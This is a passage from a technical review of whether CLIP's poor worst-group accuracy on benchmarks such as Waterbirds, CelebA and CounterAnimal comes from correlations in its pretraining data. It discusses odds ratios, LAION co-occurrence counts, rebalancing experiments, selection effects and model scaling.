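The theorems are relevant only to $P(L\mid C_i)$ for the pretraining correlation. The probabilities below are invented and, for simplicity, based on the assumption that exactly one cause applies. The last column adds a second observation, that in both classes the classifier is more accurate on images whose background matches the class. Suppose this observation has a 90% chance of appearing under either kind of reliance and a 10% chance otherwise.

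| Cause | Probability beforehand | Chance of a low score | Probability after a low score | Probability after the background gap as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance learned from a pretraining correlation | 30% | 90% | 39% | 59% |
| Reliance with another source, such as the class name | 20% | 80% | 23% | 35% |
| Class offset | 30% | 80% | 35% | 6% |
| None of these | 20% | 10% | 3% | under 1% |

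The low score raises the probability of a pretraining shortcut only from 30% to 39%, because two other causes would produce a low score almost as often. Even with a better theorem, one proving that a pretraining correlation always leads to a low score, the probability would rise only to 42%.

The background gap is more useful because it makes a class offset unlikely. But the odds between the two kinds of reliance stay at 27 to 16, because the gap is equally likely under both. Only evidence that is more likely under one than the other would change those odds, such as whether the gap persists with species names, or whether it shrinks when a model learns from data without the correlation.

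## Studies that measure or change the data a model learns from

To show that CLIP learned from its pretraining data to use the background, researchers would need to know how often each type of bird appears with each background in those data, and they would need evidence that changing this frequency changes the classifier's errors. Finding a correlation in the data isn't enough, since an ideal contrastive model can ignore a correlated feature, as Cai and colleagues proved. An experiment with altered data explains an existing model's errors only if that model's own data contained the correlation.

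An odds ratio summarises the correlation. If $n_{WL}$ is the number of waterbirds on land, and the other counts follow the same pattern, with the bird first and the background second, then

$$\mathrm{OR}=\frac{n_{WW}\,n_{LL}}{n_{WL}\,n_{LW}}.$$

The odds ratio between bird type and background is 1 when the two are unrelated. Adding waterbird pictures with the same mix of backgrounds doesn't change it, so it measures the correlation separately from the class frequencies, which could cause a class offset. The ratio is about 359 in the Waterbirds training split, and the ratio between blond hair and being a woman is about 15 in the CelebA training split. Supporting a claim about pretraining requires measuring the same two ratios in web data.

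### Which data researchers can count

Nobody outside OpenAI can make this count for the checkpoints that researchers test most often, because OpenAI's pretraining data is not public, as Qu and Xie (2025) note in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*. LAION-400M is a public set of about 400 million image-text pairs that its makers built to imitate OpenAI's data. CLIP models trained on it are also public, so researchers can examine both the data and the resulting classifier.

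Counts from LAION-400M may not hold for OpenAI's data. LAION-400M excludes image-caption pairs with a CLIP similarity below 0.3. If the CLIP model used for this filter already matched mallards on lakes with their captions better than mallards in woods, the filter would have strengthened the correlation between bird and background.

The count should also reflect how CLIP learns, which is by matching pictures with captions. It should therefore include only waterbirds that a caption names, and take the background from the picture. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) describes a suitable procedure for single concepts. It indexes captions by the concepts they mention, tags images automatically, and finds the pairs in which both image and caption contain the concept. For Waterbirds, a researcher would find captions that name each species and tag their pictures as water or land.

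No one seems to have published a count of this kind for the two Waterbirds classes in LAION or DataComp, or for hair colour by gender. Such counts therefore haven't been compared with zero-shot group errors on either benchmark, though a few studies come close.

### Counts and similarities set against errors

Wang and colleagues counted backgrounds in a small sample of LAION-5B, a larger LAION dataset, for CounterAnimal, their benchmark of animals on backgrounds where CLIP's accuracy is high ("easy") or low ("hard"). They searched for each animal's name, took the 100 closest images, and counted how many showed each of two backgrounds, leaving out cartoons and unclear cases. For three birds, the two backgrounds were water and dry ground. Black swans appeared on water 13 times and never on the ground, water ouzels 31 times on water and four times on the ground, and ostriches 30 times on the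 ground and never on water.

For 42 animals, the counted backgrounds are the same two that the benchmark compares. The easy background was more common for 34 of these animals and less common for seven, with one tie, so CLIP tends to be more accurate on common backgrounds. The counts are much worse at predicting how much accuracy drops. For a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, accuracy fell by an average of 30 points from the easy to the hard background when the easy one was more common, and by 28 points when it was less common.

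Selection may explain part of this, since Wang and colleagues kept only animals whose accuracy varied by more than five points. The top 100 search results are also a doubtful sample. If the search tool ranks images by CLIP similarity, it will favour pictures that CLIP already associates with the name. *Concept Regions Matter* attributes CounterAnimal's accuracy drops mainly to viewpoint, scale and confusion between similar animals, so some of the errors may not come from backgrounds.

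Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, compared Waterbirds with LAION-400M, the training data for the CLIP model they tested. For each test image, they found the most similar LAION image, using cosine similarity between CLIP embeddings. The model's zero-shot accuracy at telling waterbirds from landbirds rose strongly with this similarity.

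However, an image's similarity to the training data doesn't directly measure how often its subject and background occur together there. A gull pasted onto bamboo may be far from every LAION image because gulls rarely appear in forests, or because the pasted picture looks odd. The measure also leaves out captions. For CelebA, Mayilvahanan and colleagues related similarity to accuracy at predicting gender, so their result doesn't cover hair colour.

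Qu and Xie did measure co-occurrence, but between words in captions. They took the 21,718 words that appear more than 10,000 times in LAION-400M captions and calculated the pointwise mutual information of each pair:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(c_1,c_2)=\log\frac{p(c_1,c_2)}{p(c_1)\,p(c_2)}.$$

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is positive when two words appear together more often than their separate frequencies predict. Researchers generated 200,000 images that each show an ImageNet object with a second object. A ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M was 14 points more accurate on the top 5% of pairs by PMI than on the bottom 5%. The gap was 13.4 points in the largest of the four models they tested.

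The correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97. This must describe averages over many images, because single right or wrong answers couldn't follow PMI so closely when accuracy at the extremes differs by only 14 points. The trend is smooth, but most individual errors have other causes. Qu and Xie also pasted small pictures of second objects onto real ImageNet photographs and found a correlation of 0.75 and a gap of 10 points. Because this changes the test image rather than the training data, it is good evidence that the second object affects the answer but weaker evidence that co-occurrence is the reason. Objects that rarely appear together in captions may also look less alike or make stranger pictures.

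The same method could supply the caption half of a Waterbirds count. In the combination

$$\mathrm{PMI}(W,\text{water})+\mathrm{PMI}(L,\text{land})-\mathrm{PMI}(W,\text{land})-\mathrm{PMI}(L,\text{water}),$$

where $W$ and $L$ stand for names of waterbirds and landbirds, the separate frequencies cancel and leave the logarithm of the odds ratio. Captions often omit the background, so the picture half would still need image tags.

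### Gender associations in LAION-400M

Researchers know much more about gender in web data. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled the people in the 375.7 million LAION pairs whose links still worked at download. An object detector drew a box around each person, and the team kept the 199.9 million boxes at least 30 pixels on each side. Three multimodal chat models labelled perceived gender in a sample of three million boxes. The team then trained and tested a classifier on 100,000 of these boxes, mostly ones where all three models agreed, and used it to label the rest.

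The classifier was 97.2% accurate on held-out boxes. Two people checked 648 images and found no cases where it confused men with women, though it sometimes inferred gender from clothing when a person was mostly hidden.

Girrbach and colleagues then took words for social roles, such as "sailor" and "client". For each word, they found the captions that contain it, kept those whose pictures show only women or only men, and calculated the share with women. They compared this share with the word's association with women in CLIP models trained on the same data. For a word $c$, a set $F$ of images of women and a set $M$ of images of men, the association is

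$$d(c)=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in F}\cos(x,c)-\operatorname{mean}_{x\in M}\cos(x,c)}{\operatorname{sd}_{x\in F\cup M}\cos(x,c)}.$$

Across 2,261 words, a straight line explained 71% of the variance in $d$ when the test images came from LAION-400M. With images from two other sources, it explained 57% and 64%. The pattern held across 12 CLIP models but was weaker for a second list with more general words. Curved fits explained only one to three percentage points more.

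This is strong evidence that CLIP's gender associations follow those in its data. According to the abstract, a linear fit predicts 60–70% of gender bias. This figure is the share of the variation between words that the fit explains, not the share of each association that the data caused. The line would fit equally well if CLIP exaggerated every association threefold, or shifted every word towards men by the same amount. Any words on the list that refer to one gender by definition, such as "actress", would improve the fit. All 12 models learned from LAION-400M, so the study can't show what a different dataset would have produced.

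An association is also different from an error rate. Gender's effect on a CelebA classifier depends on how the two hair prompts differ in their similarity to men and women with the same hair. Girrbach and colleagues don't include hair colour in their main results, but a researcher could use their method to calculate the share of women among pictures whose captions contain "blond" or "blonde". The two spellings need separate counts, because English writers traditionally use "blonde" for women and zero-shot papers use both in their prompts. The annotations also include a machine-written description of each person. The published examples mention hair colour, so combining the descriptions with the gender labels should give all four counts for an odds ratio.

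### Rebalancing the data before training

Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, tested whether changing such correlations in the pretraining data changes the model. They labelled perceived gender and occupation in the pictures and captions of Google's WebLI dataset and removed about 10% of the pairs. Let $s$ be 1 for pairs that show or mention one gender and 0 otherwise, $\pi$ the desired share of such pairs, and $y$ an indicator for an occupation. Their algorithm looks for weights $q$ that satisfy

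$$\big|\mathbb E[q\,(s-\pi)]\big|\le\epsilon_R,\qquad \big|\mathbb E[q\,(s-\pi)\,y]\big|\le\epsilon_D$$

for every gender category and occupation, with small tolerances $\epsilon_R$ and $\epsilon_D$, and keeps pairs according to these weights. The left-hand condition balances the numbers of men and women, and together the two remove the correlation between gender and occupation. In a further version of the data, they also removed correlations between gender and "proxies" such as computers and briefcases, which could link gender to an occupation indirectly.

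They trained more than 150 models and varied when each one received the balanced data. The models' general tendency to match ordinary pictures to "man" rather than "woman", which resembles a class offset, depended mostly on the data used last, even when that data made up only the final 10% of training. The association between gender and occupation, which is closer to attribute reliance, changed gradually as the models spent more of their training on balanced data, whether that data came first or last. Balancing made no significant difference to how well the models recognised gender, so an attribute can stay readable from the embedding while its link with a label weakens.

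Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also trained SigLIP models on ten billion examples from a filtered part of WebLI, with and without balancing. They gave each model one picture of a man and one of a woman and had it choose the person who better matched an occupation. The table gives the largest gap for any occupation, in percentage points, between how often the model chose the man and how often it chose the woman.

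| Source of test images | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 |

A gap of 38.8 points means the model chose one gender 69.4% of the time. Balancing reduced the largest gaps by 12% to 28% of their original size. This is direct evidence that a correlation in pretraining data contributes to an association in the model, and it is stronger evidence than any correlation across words.

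Most of the gap remained, however, so we cannot assume that a correlation in the data explains the whole of an association. Labelling errors may have left some of the correlation in place, and other objects and words may still have carried it. The SigLIP data was also balanced using the version with proxies, which had reduced occupation bias less than the simpler version in the earlier experiments. Noise also biases a maximum over gaps upwards, just as it biases a worst-group score downwards.

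Mayilvahanan and colleagues took a LAION subset of 199.8 million images as pretraining data and removed the 8.3 million that were more similar to a set of ImageNet sketches than any ImageNet training image was. CLIP's accuracy on the sketches fell from 48.6% to 43.2%, while its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell only from 62.1% to 61.6%. Removing about 4% of the data can therefore measurably lower accuracy, mainly on images similar to those removed.

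No later study seems to have changed how often birds appear with particular backgrounds, or hair colours with genders, and then pretrained CLIP again. Sarridis and colleagues compared curated and uncurated datasets, but these differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of those pairings.

### Fine-tuning on coloured backgrounds

Fine-tuning, which continues training a pretrained model on a smaller dataset, takes much less compute than pretraining. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ColoredCOCO, which has nine classes of objects on coloured backgrounds. In training, each class appears on its own colour in 80% of images and on one of ten other colours in the remaining 20%. In the shifted test images, each object appears on a colour that belongs to another class. They trained some models on captions that name only the object, and others on captions that also name the background colour.

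| Encoder and training | Accuracy with the training correlation | Accuracy on other classes' colours |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, zero-shot | 69.7 | 68.3 |
| ResNet-50, CLIP loss, object captions | 95.7 | 0.8 |
| ResNet-50, CLIP loss, object and colour captions | 94.1 | 0.2 |
| ResNet-50, supervised | 94.4 | 5.3 |
| ViT-B/16, zero-shot | 73.1 | 71.2 |
| ViT-B/16, CLIP loss, object captions | 97.9 | 21.0 |
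| ViT-B/16, CLIP loss, object and colour captions | 97.1 | 1.7 |
| ViT-B/16, supervised | 94.8 | 1.3 |

Before fine-tuning, changing the colours lowered accuracy by less than two points. After fine-tuning, most of the models misclassified nearly every image that had another class's colour. Random guessing would get 11% right, so these models were following the colour. They could probably still recognise the objects. If the test images in the middle column have the same 80-to-20 mix as the training images, the ResNet-50 trained on object captions got at least 78% right on colours that belonged to no class.

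The study lacks a control model fine-tuned on random colours, but the evidence for a shortcut is still strong because the correlation is known and the colour effect appeared only after training on it. The result shows that training with CLIP's loss can create a shortcut, but not that web pretraining created one for birds. With nine classes and formulaic captions, a model needs to learn little beyond the colour, whereas Xue and colleagues' theory predicts that varied web captions can protect against shortcuts. Only the zero-shot rows reflect pretraining, and they show almost no reliance on colour.

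### An experiment for Waterbirds

To test directly whether low worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds originates in pretraining, researchers could vary the correlation between bird type and background in CLIP's pretraining data, as Kirichenko and colleagues did in the Waterbirds training split. They could start from LAION-400M, find the pairs whose captions name a waterbird or landbird, and label each picture's background as water or land. They would then build several datasets with the same number of pictures of each bird type and identical pairs on all other subjects. The datasets would differ only in the share of birds shown on their matching background, water for waterbirds and land for landbirds.

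| Share of each bird type on its matching background | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0.11 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 9 |
| 95% | 361 |

Another dataset would keep the natural mix. The 25% version is especially informative because it reverses the correlation. A model that relies on backgrounds only because of this correlation should then lean towards predicting "waterbird" for images with land backgrounds.

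The rarest combination of bird and background limits the size of the experiment. If LAION had 100,000 usable pictures of waterbirds on land, the 25% version could contain at most about 133,000 waterbirds, and the same limit would apply to every other version. Pasting birds onto new backgrounds would remove this limit, but models might learn from the traces of pasting, so each version would need the same number of pasted pictures.

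All models should share one architecture and one set of training settings, with several random seeds per dataset. The comparison of OpenAI's CLIP with CLIPpy in *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* can't isolate the effect of data, because the two models also differ in design and training. Training matched models takes a manageable amount of compute. Mayilvahanan and colleagues needed several days on eight A100 GPUs to train each ViT-B/32, so training on five datasets with three seeds each would take a few months on the same number of GPUs.

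Every model would get the same prompts and the same paired test of background reliance. One set of prompts should use "waterbird" and "landbird", and another should use species names. Let $R$ be the share of answers that change with the background, less the control rate. The fraction of the reliance that the natural correlation accounts for is then

$$\frac{R_{\text{natural}}-R_{50\%}}{R_{\text{natural}}}.$$

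If $R$ were 30% with the natural mix and 12% with the balanced one, the correlation would account for 60% of the reliance. If using species names removed the remaining 12%, the word "water" would be the likely source. If worst-group accuracy changed but $R$ did not, that would suggest a class offset or poorer recognition of birds.

A null result would be harder to interpret, because pictures of boats, fish and fishermen could still link waterbirds to water indirectly. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues suggest a similar indirect link, in which cockpits could connect pilots to men because men are associated with machines. Balancing the pictures of boats, fish and fishermen as well would test this explanation. For OpenAI's checkpoints, even a clear positive result would be indirect evidence, because the odds ratio in their training data would still be unknown.

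## A test built from CLIP's own errors

Sagawa and colleagues designed Waterbirds for networks that learn from its training split, so they did not base its groups on the web data CLIP learned from. Wang and colleagues raise a similar problem with the tests that gave CLIP its reputation for robustness, most of which are ImageNet variants made to expose the weaknesses of ImageNet-trained networks. CLIP may have learned different spurious features from web data, and a test that leaves them out would make it look more robust than it is. They therefore built CounterAnimal, a set of animal photographs selected using a CLIP model's errors.

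### Does the argument apply to Waterbirds and CelebA?

The argument applies better to high scores than to low ones. A zero-shot model could ignore gender on CelebA and still rely on some other attribute elsewhere. CLIP, for example, relied on a baby being in the picture to recognise a pacifier. A high CelebA score is therefore weak evidence of general robustness.

A low score shows that the model has a weakness, but not where it came from. Waterbirds does seem to detect CLIP's use of backgrounds, since accuracy fell in both classes in *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* when bird and background didn't match. Web photographs probably also show waterbirds mostly on water, though not necessarily 95% of the time.

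Wang and colleagues sorted photographs by one model's accuracy and used counts from a small LAION sample only as a check. Ideally, a test that fits a model's training data would start from counts in that data. A researcher would use them to find animals that usually appear on one background, then test the model on photographs of those animals on a rarer one.

### How Wang and colleagues built CounterAnimal

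They took animal names from ImageNet's 1,000 classes and collected the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a site where people share sightings of wild species. They removed mislabelled, damaged and ambiguous photographs by hand, along with any where the animal was mostly hidden or too small in the frame. They then labelled each background as one of 14 types, such as water, snow, grass or sky, and left out unclear cases.

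Next, they classified the photographs zero-shot with a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, using all 1,000 ImageNet classes as the options. They kept an animal if the model's accuracy varied by more than 5% between backgrounds. Photographs with the highest-accuracy background became the animal's "easy" group, and those with the lowest-accuracy background became its "hard" group. The final dataset has 45 animals, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. A model's drop is its easy accuracy minus its hard accuracy, averaged over the animals with equal weight.

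For polar bears, which the dataset calls "ice bears", the easy background is snow and the hard one is grass. The selecting model recognised 97.62% of the bears on snow and 70.91% of those on grass. These percentages fit 123 of 126 photographs and 78 of 110, which gives the 26.7-point drop a standard error of about 4.5 points, so sampling error is unlikely to explain it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to associate polar bears with snow. In their LAION sample, 17 pictures showed the bears on snow and one showed them on grass. But the dataset's snow and grass groups contain different bears, so the drop is weaker evidence that the model relies on the background than a paired test would give.

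The class name could also contribute. If the prompt said "ice bear", the word "ice" might have raised the scores of snowy pictures, much as "waterbird" might raise the scores of pictures with lakes. Water snakes had the largest drop for both the selecting model, from 68.9% in water to 1.2% on the ground, and OpenAI's ViT-B/32, from 72.9% to 8.6%.

### CLIP models and ImageNet models

Every model in the next table does worse on the hard photographs, including those trained on ImageNet labels.

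| Network | Training | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | CLIP, LAION-400M (selecting model) | 67.1 | 37.0 | 30.2 |
| ViT-B/32 | CLIP, LAION-2B | 72.9 | 48.7 | 24.2 |
| ViT-B/32 | CLIP, OpenAI's data | 69.1 | 45.6 | 23.5 |
| ViT-B/32 | CLIP, DataComp-1B | 76.0 | 53.7 | 22.2 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet labels | 79.8 | 64.4 | 15.5 |
| ViT-H/14, 384 pixels | CLIP, DFN-5B | 90.2 | 83.7 | 6.6 |
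| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet labels | 89.1 | 81.5 | 7.7 |

Among the ViT-B/32 networks, the one trained on ImageNet has the smallest drop. Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet models are more robust to the spurious features in CounterAnimal. The dataset's project page, *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, states more broadly that they are "more robust than CLIPs". That claim is too broad even on this test, because a CLIP model, the ViT-H/14, has the smallest drop of any model.

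ImageNet networks also have an advantage in accuracy, since they learned from labelled examples of exactly these classes. In the margin model, the hard photographs lower the margin by about 0.61 standard deviations for OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and 0.47 for the ImageNet model. If OpenAI's model matched the ImageNet model's accuracy on the easy photographs, a shift of 0.61 would lower its accuracy by about 21 points instead of 23.5. The ImageNet model's higher starting accuracy therefore explains only part of the difference between the two models' drops.

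### The effect of selecting photographs by a model's errors

The selection rule tends to select backgrounds where the LAION-400M model did badly for any reason, including chance. Suppose an animal has two background groups of 100 photographs each, and the model's true accuracy is 50% on both. The measured accuracies would still differ by more than five points about 44% of the time, and the average gap in those cases would be about 9.6 points. With more than two backgrounds to choose from, chance gaps of more than five points would be more common.

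However, chance can't explain most of the 30-point drop. Wang and colleagues report results by animal for four other CLIP models, and the easy group was easier in 176 of the 180 comparisons. The exceptions were beavers (twice), hyenas and king snakes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that, for hyenas and beavers, their procedure may have overfitted to the model used for selection.

A harder problem is that models with similar training may make similar mistakes for reasons unrelated to backgrounds. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found a related effect in language tasks, where filtering a test set using one model's errors never raised the rankings of models built on the same pretrained model. The paper warns that such a test can be unfairly hard for them.

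Wang and colleagues reply that the bias towards CLIP is deliberate, because they wanted to find CLIP's spurious features. They also repeated the procedure using an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 to do the selecting, and called the result CounterAnimal-I. The next table compares the drops on the two versions.

| Model | CounterAnimal (CLIP selected) | CounterAnimal-I (ImageNet model selected) | Mean |
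|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, CLIP on LAION-400M | 30.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 |
| ViT-B/32, CLIP on OpenAI's data | 23.5 | 19.8 | 21.7 |
| ViT-B/32, ImageNet labels | 15.5 | 22.9 | 19.2 |
| ResNet-50, CLIP on OpenAI's data | 23.3 | 18.3 | 20.8 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | 15.4 | 27.7 | 21.6 |

The comparison reverses, and ImageNet models now have the larger drops. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the two kinds of training data contain different spurious features. The hard background does differ for some animals, such as ostriches, where it is water in CounterAnimal and rock in CounterAnimal-I. But the reversal would also occur if models with similar training shared errors of any other kind. Averaged over both versions, neither kind of training has a consistent advantage, so CounterAnimal alone is poor evidence that CLIP is less robust than ImageNet models.

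CounterAnimal-I also helps to measure how much the selection step inflated the selecting model's own drop. On that version, all four ViT-B/32 CLIP models drop by 19.6 to 19.8 points. On CounterAnimal, the selecting model's drop is about seven points larger than the average of the other three. Most of that excess is probably due to using the model's own errors in the selection step.

Wang and colleagues also ran the test with the averaged text embeddings of OpenAI's 80 prompt templates. The selecting model's drop shrank from 30.2 to 23.5 points, and they infer that the procedure overfitted mainly to the original prompt rather than to the checkpoint. However, the drops of the other three ViT-B/32 CLIP models also shrank, by 3.4 to 5.5 points. The selecting model still had the largest drop of the 28 CLIP models tested, so some overfitting to the checkpoint probably remains.

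### What else differs between the photographs

Natural photographs avoid the pasted look of Waterbirds, but they can differ in more than the background, including the animal's pose, colour, distance and how much of it is visible. Flamingos are usually flying when seen against the sky and standing when seen in water. Ptarmigans and Arctic foxes are white in winter and brown in summer, so a change from snow to grass often changes the animal's colour too.

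In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, cropping each image to the animal and making the background grey reduced the drop for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 only from 15.0 to 8.5 points. Backgrounds may not account for all of this 6.5-point reduction, because cropping also makes distant animals larger. The drop hardly changed for two other models, a ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp and a ViT-H/14 trained on DFN-5B.

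*Concept Regions Matter* uses a different method and also traces much of the drop to causes other than the background. It groups an image's patches into regions, blocks the model's attention to one region at a time, and measures how much the similarity to the predicted class falls. It then checks whether the important regions lie on the animal or the background. CLIP's ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, and the paper attributes 6.23% and 7.26%, respectively, to the background. If these are shares of the errors, the background explains only about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rate.

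That figure is probably too low. The method counts only errors, so it misses cases where a familiar background helps the model answer correctly, such as when it recognises a water ouzel partly by the water. It may also miss cases where two causes combine. A jaguar looks like a cheetah, so their scores may be close enough for the background to determine which is higher.

The same paper introduces COVAR, a set of pictures edited to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes on 20 kinds of background. ViT-B/16 was 23.8 points less accurate on these pictures than on the originals, although the editing may have made some objects harder to recognise. Changing the object's scale cut accuracy further, from 52.2% to 25.0%, and changing the viewpoint cut it to 26.1%. Ordinary differences in distance and pose could therefore produce a gap as large as CounterAnimal's.

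Some animals in CounterAnimal allow a better comparison, because the easy background for one is the hard background for another. The table below gives the accuracy of two models that were not used to select the photographs.

| Animal | Easy and hard background | OpenAI's ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 on LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water ouzel | water, ground | 77.7, 38.3 | 94.2, 90.1 |
| Black swan | water, ground | 96.6, 84.0 | 99.0, 86.8 |
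| Ostrich | ground, water | 81.6, 66.4 | 93.2, 91.2 |
| Ptarmigan | snow, grass | 89.5, 53.3 | 100.0, 80.4 |
| Prairie chicken | grass, snow | 60.6, 32.2 | 83.8, 41.4 |

Photographs of the first three birds form something like a small Waterbirds test with natural images. CLIP is more accurate on water for ouzels and swans but less accurate for ostriches, so photographs on water can't simply be harder in general. Prairie chickens, unlike ptarmigans, don't turn white in winter, so a seasonal color change can't explain their results. Backgrounds probably affect CLIP's answers for some animals, though pose and distance may also differ between the photographs. The effect varies a lot by model and is small for ouzels and ostriches with ViT-L/14.

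Zaazou and Thomas restore a training split with a known correlation, using pairs such as ptarmigans and prairie chickens. They train classifiers on photographs where each animal appears on only one background, and test them mostly on the reverse pairings. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that edit image representations, uses the easy photographs for training and validation and the hard ones for testing. It repeats the view that CLIP's drop in accuracy shows reliance on the background, but does not mention the selection effect or the other differences between the groups.

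### Larger models and more data

Wang and colleagues found that larger CLIP models had smaller drops, while more pretraining data did not necessarily help. Sarridis and colleagues found nearly the opposite on UrbanCars, where worst-group accuracy had almost no correlation with model size (0.05) but a moderate correlation with the amount of data (0.41).

The disagreement over size persists even when the networks appear to be the same. The table lists four CLIP models trained on LAION-2B, from smallest to largest. The margin shift, in standard deviations, is calculated from the easy and hard accuracies.

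| Network | CounterAnimal easy | CounterAnimal hard | Drop | Margin shift | UrbanCars worst group | COVAR, edited backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 82.2 | 66.3 | 16.0 | 0.50 | 72.8 | 59.7 |
| ViT-H/14 | 85.7 | 73.1 | 12.6 | 0.45 | 48.8 | 60.2 |
| ViT-g/14 | 86.8 | 73.3 | 13.5 | 0.50 | 70.0 | not tested |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 87.6 | 77.0 | 10.6 | 0.42 | 78.4 | 61.6 |

CounterAnimal's drop is a third smaller for the largest network than for the smallest, but the margin shift is only a sixth smaller. About half of the apparent gain in robustness therefore comes from better recognition of animals in general. The UrbanCars score is also the minimum over eight groups in a two-way choice, so changing the threshold can move it sharply. CounterAnimal averages over 45 animals and has 1,000 possible answers, so such swings are less likely.

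The second object in UrbanCars may matter even more. The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when everything matched, 0.49 when only the background conflicted with the car, and 0.25 when only the second object did. Larger models may therefore do fairly well with unusual backgrounds on both benchmarks but gain much less when a misleading object is present.

The two studies mostly cover different ranges of dataset size. Going from LAION-400M to LAION-2B reduced CounterAnimal's drop by only 0.9 points for ViT-B/16 and 1.6 for ViT-L/14. Models trained on these two datasets also have similar average UrbanCars scores, 60.3% and 62.2%. The correlation of 0.41 comes from datasets of 13 million to 12.8 billion images, and models trained on the smallest barely recognise anything. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues report a similar benefit from more data at smaller sizes. A ViT-B/16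 trained on 140 million DataComp images had a drop of 21.7 points, compared with 16.1 for one trained on the full dataset.

Models trained on curated data do better in both studies, but the selection effect complicates this result too. On CounterAnimal, accuracy drops 3.9 points less for a ViT-B/16 trained on the filtered DataComp-1B than for one trained on LAION-2B. On CounterAnimal-I, the difference is only 0.3 points. For ViT-L/14, the difference shrinks from 6.6 points on CounterAnimal to 3.9 on CounterAnimal-I. Part of the apparent benefit of curation may come from selecting the photographs with a model trained on LAION data.
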